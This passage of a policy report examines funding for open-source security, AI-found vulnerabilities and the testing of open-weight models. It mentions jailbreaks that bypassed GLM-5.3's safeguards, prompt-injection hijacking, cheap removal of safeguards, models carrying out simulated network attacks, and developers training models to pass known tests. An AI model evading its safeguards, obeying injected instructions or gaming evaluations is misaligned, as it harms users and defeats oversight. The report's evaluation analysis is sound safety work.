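In *Building a Method*, published that November, Domenech Burin describes how the agency now picks measurements. Staff start with the goal of a contract, write a question whose answer would show whether the project has met it, and only then choose the data. For curl the goal was to reduce a backlog of 122 known bugs, so they count closed issues and measure how long they took to close. They interpret the numbers with the maintainers' help, because a rise in CVEs may reflect a better search for vulnerabilities, as it did at OpenSSL, and a fall in commits may mean a project needs less upkeep. They also had to build a tool to reconstruct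 projects' past security practices, since they had no record of old Scorecard results. The agency plans to start recording measurements when a project applies.

### What a fund for testing models should record

None of these studies covered AI models, so any lessons for routine scrutiny of open-weight models are inferences. The need to start early should still apply, because a fund cannot collect a baseline afterwards. Before it pays anyone, it could run the same behavioural evaluations on the models it will support and on similar ones it won't, and record exactly which version of the weights it tested. It should keep some of the tests secret. Otherwise a developer could train a model to pass them, much as a software project can add a SECURITY.md file to pass a security check without becoming more secure.

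The fund should also record how much effort went into each search. Suppose testers spend 100 hours on a model in the first year and find 5 serious failures, then spend 400 hours the next year and find 10. The count has doubled even though the rate of finding failures has halved, from 5 per 100 hours to 2.5. The lower rate doesn't prove the model is safer, because testers may have found the easiest failures first. Repeating the first year's tests on the new version would help show whether it is safer.

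For each confirmed failure, the fund should record how serious it was, how long the developer took to respond, and whether the next release still fails the same test. These are outcomes, whereas the number of tests run or reports published measures only activity.

The fund should require all applicants to let researchers use their data, even if they are turned down. If it has 40 equally strong applications and money for 20, it could choose by lottery. That would cost almost nothing extra and allow a fair comparison between funded and unfunded projects, which no open-source security fund appears to have had. The fund should keep testing both groups after the grants end, because Tidelift's experience suggests that some of the work will stop when the payments stop.

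## AI-found flaws and the cost of fixing them, 2025 and 2026

When technology companies set up the CII and Alpha-Omega, finding a serious flaw in a large library was slow, skilled work. AI models have since cut that work from weeks of an expert's time to minutes of a machine's, according to Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter that Amazon, Google, JPMorganChase and others signed in June 2026. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, counted 14,090 vulnerabilities that its AI system had found in open-source software, according to The DropTimes' *Unit 42 Says AI System Found 14,090 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Somebody still has to decide whether each one is real, prepare a fix that breaks nothing else, and release it. Maintainers were already short of time for this before the number of reports grew.

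### From poor reports to too many good ones

Maintainers have complained about AI-assisted reports since at least the spring of 2025, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). At first they complained that the reports were poor. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, ended the project's bug bounties for good in January 2026 because low-quality AI reports were overwhelming it. curl was one of the German fund's first projects.

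A bounty works badly when guessing takes almost no effort. If it pays $1,000 and a machine-written report has a 2 per cent chance of being right, each report is worth an average of $20 to the sender. Someone who can produce one in a minute has reason to send as many as possible. If the maintainers spend an hour on each report, they spend 50 hours for every real flaw they find.

In the spring of 2026 the reports got much better. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, dates the change to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a restricted group, and to similar programmes OpenAI started soon afterwards. He told Poireault that maintainers were now receiving a flood of genuine findings, and that even Stenberg had come to see the value of AI tools.

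Many of the genuine findings were duplicates. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Raymond's "many eyes" argument relied on people searching in different ways, which they don't do when they run the same model on the same code.

OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to about 70. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a set of image-processing tools, says it takes 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. At that rate, reading OpenSSL's inbox would take 35 to 70 hours a month, up from between 4.5 and 9. OpenSSL now has paid staff to do this, but a volunteer with the same inbox would need to spend about 8 to 16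 hours on it every weekend.

Across all software, the CVE catalogue gained 88,601 entries in 2026 by 29 October, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. That was up 125.3 per cent on the same date in 2025, which implies about 39,300 entries then. Some of the rise must reflect harder searching, as it did at OpenSSL after Heartbleed, but maintainers still have to deal with the flaws.

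Maintainers still receive poor reports. Those who run Lodash, a JavaScript library, close about 95 per cent of the reports they receive, and many of those include a demonstration that runs. A demonstration may run without revealing a flaw, for instance if it uses the library in a way its developers never intended. Judging this requires someone who knows what the software is for. An engineer at the Rust Foundation suggests that projects publish one sentence on their intended use, to help both AI scanners and maintainers decide whether a report matters.

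### The PHP flaw that waited for a fix

PHP, a programming language, runs about 70 per cent of the websites whose server-side language is known. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external security audit in years, which OSTIF organised and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a developer under contract to the PHP Foundation noticed signs of another flaw. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at certain moments, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker might be able to exploit that, but nobody could yet show how.

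The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the volunteers and staff on PHP's security team then drafted several possible fixes. Each would have broken existing programs, opened new ways to crash a server, or required changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. The few developers who understood that part of PHP had other responsibilities, and the work stalled and restarted for months.

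On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to use the flaw to run code on a server, and OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The foundation then assigned several people to the problem full-time, and they eventually worked through weekends. The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after those reports and well over a year after the first signs.

The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both a lack of resources and the way the team made decisions. It was asking for donations in the same post, which gave it a reason to stress the lack of resources and makes its admission about decisions more persuasive. A grant can pay for a second expert on PHP's memory management, but it cannot resolve disagreements within the security team, which has since started moving to majority votes.

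Jeff Borek and Mike Linksvayer argue in OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) that funders should pay for audits and also for the expertise, testing, decisions and maintenance needed to resolve findings. The German agency's funding had led to the discovery of a critical flaw, but PHP servers stayed exposed until people had time to finish fixing it.

AI can also write patches, which could eventually end the shortage. Google credits its CodeMender agent with 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. But maintainers still have to judge what enters an official release, according to the article Zorz summarises, which six authors wrote for a policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery. PHP's developers faced this problem when they had several possible patches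 and could not agree on which drawback to accept. More patches from a model would not have helped much. PHP's team now uses AI to check reports and group duplicates, but a person makes every decision. Projects may delegate more as models improve, but for now each extra patch takes up some of a reviewer's time.

### The $12.5 million and the engineers in residence

In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI promised a combined $12.5 million. AWS contributed $2.5 million. Several of these companies sell the models that now find the flaws. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money.

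Alpha-Omega wants at least 10,000 critical projects to use advanced AI security tools before attackers can get them, and at least 100,000 maintainers to be able to adopt the tools. Spread over 10,000 projects, $12.5 million is $1,250 each, or five hours at OpenSSL's 2014 consulting rate. That might cover tools and guidance, but it leaves almost nothing for people's time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned in the Linux Foundation's announcement that grant money alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams.

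Some of the other new money has the same limitation. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announces another $5.5 million for the company's Secure Open Source Fund, but part of that is credit for Microsoft's cloud service, which can pay for scanning but not for maintainers' time.

Since May 2026 Alpha-Omega has also funded security staff on a larger scale than before. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* lists 26 security engineers in residence, whom open-source organisations hire with its grants to find, check and help fix flaws. They work in 11 "ecosystems", including Rust, PHP, Node.js, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. One of the 11 is actually the audit broker OSTIF, where six researchers are working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues.

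Alpha-Omega expects the engineers to validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or about 11 per engineer per week, which is plausible. It projected that total from two-week surveys of the engineers themselves, along with its figures of about 2,500 contacts with projects, 380 requests for help from maintainers, and 570 guides, advisories and reusable workflows. The findings total counts a duplicate closed in five minutes the same as a flaw that took a month to repair, so it is a poor measure of how much is getting fixed.

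Some of the engineers are also finding more flaws themselves. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports the languages Erlang and Elixir, scans its own packages, and its CVEs rose from one in January to 80 in August. A community is better off finding its own flaws than leaving them for attackers, provided it can keep up with the repairs. The foundation warns that the work needs sustained funding, and so far Alpha-Omega has promised funding for two six-month periods.

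### How Drupal spent its grant

Drupal, a free system for building websites, published 256 security advisories from June to October 2026, more than in the previous 30 months combined. An advisory tells users about a flaw and usually comes with a fix.

A volunteer security team had handled Drupal's flaws for two decades. The Drupal Association, which coordinates the project, decided against using a grant to hire one full-time engineer to work beside the team. Farriss explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that Drupal's rules prevent engineers from approving their own fixes, so a full-time engineer would probably have produced findings faster than volunteers could review them.

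Paying people to find problems without paying anyone to act on them adds to the backlog. Suppose a project's volunteers receive 40 findings a month and can deal with 40. A six-month grant then pays for someone who finds 20 more each month. When the grant ends, the project has 120 known flaws that it has not fixed. If half the money had paid for finding 10 more a month and the other half for reviewing 10 more, there would be no backlog. A fund that tested AI models would have the same problem if it paid only for finding flaws.

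The Drupal Association therefore split the grant among several part-time people. Drew Webber scans the code and writes patches. Greg Knaddison and Michael Hess, both from the existing volunteer team, now get some pay for triaging reports and reviewing the patches. Neil Drumm maintains the servers that build and distribute Drupal, and two others coordinate.

The team resolved ten security issues in its first six weeks, having promised at least eight in six months. Farriss's account suggests this was partly because the team was very productive and partly because the promise was too modest, since more and better reports were arriving than she had expected. It also used an open-weight model on its own machines to sort about 40,000 old emails to the security team and flag duplicates, which kept confidential reports away from outside companies.

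It is unclear how many of the 256 advisories Drupal would have managed without the grant. Alpha-Omega credits the funded team with helping volunteers absorb the surge, and the team contributed to just over ten advisories and CVEs in its first six weeks. Farriss herself works for the organisation that received the money. Still, volunteers alone could hardly have finished fixes at least six times as fast as before while reports kept arriving in large numbers, as Drupal did.

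Farriss now thinks intake is the best place for further effort. Her team wants tools that check, before a person reads a report, whether it contains enough detail to reproduce the problem. She also argues that Drupal needs lasting funding for this work, because the reports will keep coming after the grant ends.

### GitHub's 99 reports

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried checking AI findings before maintainers saw them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in twenty reached a maintainer.

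A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven researchers at a Microsoft laboratory then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it. According to 商傳媒, this manual work took about two days per project. With 16 or 17 reports per project, that is about an hour of work per report if one researcher handled each project, or about seven hours if all seven worked on it together. If GitHub had sent 2,000 raw findings instead, the maintainers would have needed at least 1,000 hours to read them, based on the ImageMagick maintainer's lower estimate.

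By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library and one of the six projects, said fixing flaws was now the hard part and depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

In other programmes, maintainers have fixed a smaller share of the flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits keeps a running count for an initiative covering 70 codebases. Out of 2,036 potential bugs, maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 (23 per cent), and another 213 had a proposed fix waiting. The remaining 1,357 had neither, though some were probably false alarms. The chief executive of Endor Labs, a company that sells tools for managing such flaws, said in June that people had patched fewer than 5 per cent of the thousands of validated vulnerabilities from recent months.

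These rates are not a fair test of GitHub's method, because the three counts cover flaws of different ages and GitHub picked projects that had already been through its security fund. But it makes sense that maintainers act faster on a report when someone has already confirmed the problem and suggested a fix.

### Who gets the fix first

From May to July 2026, companies and the US government announced several larger schemes to receive reports of flaws found by AI and coordinate repairs. The schemes serve different groups. NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, announced in July, is also partly about AI models.

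| Scheme | Who pays or supplies staff | Who gets fixes early | What maintainers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Member companies; initial money from Alpha-Omega | Linux distributions; help for critical infrastructure | Checked reports with a patch; cover for abandoned packages |
| Athena | Chainguard and about two dozen other companies | Users of its hardened versions | Reports in batches without duplicates |
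| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Red Hat's business customers | Coordination with Red Hat |
| OSERA | An alliance of financial firms | Firms that run older versions | Vendors to patch those versions |
| Gold Eagle | US government, with private partners | Not settled; aimed partly at US critical infrastructure | A central clearinghouse for reports |

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member must supply between one and ten engineers as well as a fee. This improves on the CII's $100,000 pledges, since OpenSSL's experience showed that skilled people can be hard to find even with funding. By August, Robinson, who is also Akrites' technology chief, had received thousands of reports, and he estimated that 30 per cent were duplicates. Perron (2026), who directs its response team, told a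 security mailing list that by default Akrites would check each finding and prepare a patch before contacting a project. Linux distributions would then get the fix early, through an existing private channel, to test it. Akrites also promises to maintain any critical package that has no active maintainer.

That last promise comes closest to helping someone in Lasse Collin's position at xz. However, xz might not have qualified, because Collin was exhausted but still active in 2022.

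Athena, led by the software company Chainguard, had handled over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects by late June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). It plans to rebuild affected software in hardened versions before flaws become public. IBM and Red Hat backed Lightwell with $5 billion, and a Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's business customers. In *Strengthening open source defense layer*, Red Hat also promises coordination with maintainers.

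Many banks run the same old versions of the same components, and each bank repeats the same repairs, as Sonatype's *AI Is Forcing a New Open Source Security Model* explains. Sonatype sells tools for distributing such repairs. OSERA, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, would hire vendors to patch those versions for 12 or 24 months, according to the Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA*. This would spare maintainers from supporting old versions, but it would not pay them to improve the current one.

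Gold Eagle, which the White House announced in July, relies on existing federal powers and resources, so it may bring no new money. A government clearinghouse could still help if it stops agencies and companies from sending the same report separately. The private schemes could easily create the same duplication. The OSERA announcement warns that separate efforts risk fragmentation, and several companies belong to more than one scheme.

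Giving paying customers fixes early is a way around free riding, much like OpenSSL's support contracts. But everyone else may run flawed code for longer while a growing number of people know about the flaw. Akrites' own letter warns that each extra party holding an unpatched vulnerability makes a leak more likely. PHP had such a leak two days before the planned release, when the numbers of its two new CVEs began circulating online. The project published the fixes the next day.

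Leaks also matter more than they used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn scattered public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A published patch is a much better clue because it points to the lines that were wrong. Akrites therefore intends to measure its success by how many systems have installed a fix, rather than how many fixes it publishes. By that measure, Drupal's 256 advisories are only a start, since site operators still have to install the updates.

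## Who pays for scrutiny of open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

Before Heartbleed, much of the web relied on OpenSSL, and nobody paid for a review of its code. The most capable open-weight models get more scrutiny, because governments and rival companies test them within weeks of release. But companies then alter open-weight models and build them into their own products, and hardly anyone outside those companies has the job of checking the altered versions.

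### Who relies on open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), each day they help it handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and they summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. One was so deeply embedded in a larger system that DoorDash thought replacing it might take six months.

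It is unclear how typical these companies are. Researchers could count the web servers that ran OpenSSL by scanning the internet, but they cannot see a model on a company's own machines. Sales figures would leave out Airbnb and DoorDash, which had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The committees add that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product without disclosing its origin.

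The congressional committees concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used, but the three companies they cited are not a random sample. The two chairmen also had an interest in that conclusion, because they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Airbnb and DoorDash had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models to congressional investigators, so their figures are probably accurate.

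### What developers test

Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a stock-market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It could afford to test its models even if, as the House committees say, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published results for coding ability but none for hacking skills, safeguards, or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email.

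Two months later, Z.ai did more for GLM-5.3. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks.

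In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They published this for Anthropic, whose closed models compete with GLM, so they had a commercial reason to look for weaknesses. It would be good for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the test.

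Safety testing by developers outside China has also been uneven. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to release openly, so one company could release, after minimal checks, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta had published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral, a French developer, had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further tests of dangerous capabilities, although it had reportedly agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice.

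### What governments test

Governments pay for some of the most detailed public tests. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and tested its general ability, hacking ability, vulnerability to hijacking and safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers used a published jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on a component of the Chrome browser with no openly malicious purpose. Testing only the openly malicious requests would have made the safeguards look fairly good.

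Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looks mainly at how well open-weight models can hack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together while its developer, Moonshot AI, still controlled the weights. That is the best time to test a model, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. But the hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a selection of their tests, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network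 attack*.

GLM-5.3 has had the most attention. Irregular, a private security research firm, found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing attack code as the previous model.

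| Model | Tester | Results public (2026) | Time after release | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 8 July | 22 days | General ability, hacking, hijacking, safeguards |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | July | Up to six weeks for GLM-5.2 | Hacking |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July | 7 days after launch, before the weights came out | Hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 17 September | About three weeks | Hacking |
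| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | 29 September | About a month | Hacking, safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | By 29 October | About two months | Hacking, obeying instructions |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | About two months | Developing attack code |

Every test in the table covers hacking, and four of the seven cover the same model. Governments choose models by what attackers might do with them. UK AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they seemed likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking. A company that uses Qwen to answer customers has other worries, such as whether the model gives wrong information about refunds or reveals personal details. Of these tests, only CAISI's work on hijacking would help such a company much, and CAISI did that work on a different model.

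### Grants and donations

The AI industry has its own pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum started in October 2023. The Forum's founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members and several philanthropists have put in more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. One of the fund's aims is to make standardised outside evaluations of advanced models possible. It has made two rounds of research grants and plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that remove urgent bottlenecks in research. Such grants can pay for developing a test but not for running it on next year's models. The fund is also small, since $10 million spread over three years is about $3.3 million a year, roughly half of what Alpha-Omega paid out in 2025.

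Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to argue for independent safety audits. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. This money pays for work on what an audit should involve, so somebody else would have to pay for the audits themselves. Brundage and more than 30 other researchers have proposed a scale of "assurance levels". Level 1 is roughly today's limited outside testing, and Level 4 would be thorough enough for countries to base a treaty on.

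Brundage thinks market pressure could lead to audits even without a law, if large customers demanded them before buying and insurers before issuing a policy. Customers have little leverage over developers of open-weight models, because companies such as DoorDash don't pay for the models and so have no payment to withhold. That may change, because the House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and those users could ask for test results in return. Insurers look more promising because they could require a company to test the version it uses, whoever made the original.

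A much smaller proposal is on Manifund, a website where people ask donors to fund projects. Netan Mangal, a research engineer at the firm Secure Agentics, has asked for $13,400 to build a public safety index of open-weight models, called OSMSI. He wants to extend it from one model to more than twenty in three or four months. He would score each model on qualities such as resistance to jailbreaks, keep some of the tests private, and measure how much safety a few models lose in fine-tuning. The budget includes $8,000 for computing and no salary, because he would do the work alongside a full-time job. The listed items add up to $14,300, or $13,400 without the $900 for coffee and Red Bull. He already has a $2,000 grant from BlueDot Impact.

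Mangal argues that companies repeat much the same safety tests in private, leaving no public record of whether open-weight models are getting safer. This is plausible, though he gives no evidence of how much testing is duplicated. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the House committees reviewed companies' internal evaluation records. Companies that use open-weight models seem to pay for some scrutiny but keep the results to themselves, whereas OpenSSL's users had mostly assumed that someone else was checking. A public index would help, though Mangal's would depend on one person's spare time, as xz did.

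### What the open-source funds pay for

The open-source security funds already pay for work on the software around AI models, such as the PyTorch audit and the OpenBLAS work funded by Germany. But fixing every flaw in PyTorch would not stop it from running a dangerous model.

OpenSSF has a group for AI and machine-learning security. In November 2026 OpenSSF (2026) announced a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI, and said it had joined MOSAIC, a group trying to make AI security standards consistent. It had also supported a survey in which 58 per cent of teams shipped code faster than they could review it for security. This work mainly concerns code. Developers can also sign weights, much as they sign software with Sigstore, but a correctly signed model may still behave badly.

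None of these funds appears to pay anyone to test a model's behaviour, and neither does the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, including Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral and DoorDash. In NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the members promise to build and share open security tools and to help disclose and fix vulnerabilities. NVIDIA is contributing a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and trace. Hugging Face has given the PyTorch Foundation Safetensors, a file format that stores weights without letting them run code on the user's computer.

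In its announcement, NVIDIA mentions no membership fee, budget or duty to test models, but Akrites and the CII both asked their members for money. The Alliance does not list Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek as members, so even if every member had promised to test its own models, some of the most capable open-weight models would have been left out.

The Alliance also had a political purpose. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) reports that the White House was considering limits on access to Chinese open models when the Alliance started. NVIDIA urged policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets. NVIDIA's main example was a break-in at Hugging Face. Closed AI tools had blocked the company's forensic work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000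 actions. The case is a good argument for keeping such models available. It also shows that defenders now rely on these models, so they too need to know how well the models work.

The Linux Foundation announced that it was joining the Alliance in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), which acknowledges that AI still needs rigorous testing. The Alliance has not yet arranged for anyone to pay for that testing.

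### Which tasks nobody pays for

The most capable models get a reasonable amount of testing at release, at least for hacking, but smaller ones probably get much less. Özcan and colleagues noted that among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others. It makes sense for a security institute to start with the most dangerous models, but a small model can still mislead many customers.

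Later versions of a model also get tested if they are near the frontier. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and then GLM-5.3, and it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking before helping to test Kimi K3. But CAISI did not test any copy of GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed, although the House committees say that removing them from GLM-5.3 would take only a few thousand dollars of computing. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning had this effect and standard evaluations often failed to detect it. Airbnb's customised Qwen may therefore behave differently from any version that outsiders have tested.

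The computing for a retest can be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so ten attempts would cost about $460 and $12 respectively. Paying experts to build the network costs more, but UK AISI has already done that. However, no organisation has the job of retesting altered copies, and nobody has a list of the copies that matter. The House committees recommend systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the AI components in a product. If Congress paid for both, much of this gap would close for Chinese models, but so far they are only recommendations.

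Public reporting has improved. UK AISI tested open-weight models through much of 2025 but kept the work internal. In July 2026, it published its first analysis of how far these models trail closed ones in hacking. CAISI publishes its scores and describes its methods, even when it keeps the test questions private, and companies could do the same.

Follow-up is the weakest part of this scrutiny. OSTIF follows up its audits, but CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains no request for a fix and no date for a retest. GLM-5.3 came out within two months, and Fasano and colleagues could still get past its safeguards with simple techniques. Nobody had funded anyone to take the first findings to Z.ai and check what the company did about them. Z.ai also could not have repaired the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded, even if it had wanted to.

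## Where the comparison between code and model weights fails

OpenSSL's maintainers repaired Heartbleed by adding one check to one piece of code. Anyone could read the change and find out whether a particular server had installed it. Someone repairing an open-weight model has no equally definite thing to change or test. This limits what a fund could achieve by paying for scrutiny of models, although having the weights makes some tests cheaper.

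### A failure in one prompt out of 10,000

Durumeric and colleagues could check a server for Heartbleed by sending it one malformed heartbeat request. A repaired server ignored the request, while a vulnerable one answered. Their scanner missed some vulnerable servers because connections timed out, but it never reported a safe server as vulnerable.

A fault in a model is usually a rate. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Suppose a customer-service model reveals somebody's personal details once in every 10,000 prompts, and testers draw their prompts independently from the same mix that customers send. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, the testers need

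*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

or about 30,000 trials. With 1,000 trials, their chance would be less than 10 per cent. Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A failure this rare would still turn up about eight times a day in a system like Airbnb's, which handles about 80,000 exchanges daily.

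The cost of running 30,000 trials depends on the task. Short questions cost very little, but at UK AISI's prices for attacking its simulated company network, 30,000 attempts would cost about $36,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.4 million with GLM-5.2.

Checking a repair can take far more trials than finding the fault. Suppose retraining the model cuts the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 trials to 1 in 20,000. Testers would need roughly 470,000 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For failures rarer than 1 in 100,000, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain repeated sampling as computationally infeasible.

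*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer to each request. The researchers put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small open-weight models whose developers had trained them to refuse. They first took one answer to each request, then 10,000 answers to each. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

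| Model | On a single try | At least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on a single try. The figures in the last column may be somewhat too high, because another model judged the answers and even a tiny rate of false alarms across 10,000 answers would add some requests to the count. But false alarms alone would not easily explain why the models differ so much.

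Software testing involves chance too. OpenSSL's auditors ran one function 28.6 million times without a crash, which did not prove it could never crash. But when such a test does crash a program, a developer can usually trace the crash to particular lines, change them and rerun the same input to check the fix. A developer who retrains a model to remove a failure has to estimate the failure rate again.

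Access to the weights reduces the number of answers needed for that estimate. Angell and colleagues used a model's internals to estimate rare failure rates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough for a rate of about 1 in 10,000. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, which is an argument for open release. Jones and colleagues instead used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten.

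With both methods, testers still have to choose the right prompts. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates of the probability of a different rare behaviour, extreme use of computing resources, in ten open-weight models and two frontier ones. These estimates varied substantially with the model and the kind of prompt.

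A fund that pays for behavioural evaluation therefore gets an upper limit on how often a model fails on a stated kind of prompt. Thirty thousand trials without a failure would justify 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 for prompts like those in the test. Paying testers for each bad answer they find would make little sense, because most models will give one after enough tries.

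### Reading a model

*Increased security through open source* (2008) gives a fuller version of the "many eyes" argument, in which users also patch the bugs they find and send the patches to a central repository, from which everyone else can update. This depends on users who can read the code well enough to change it. Users of an open-weight model can find failures, but they cannot tell which weights are wrong.

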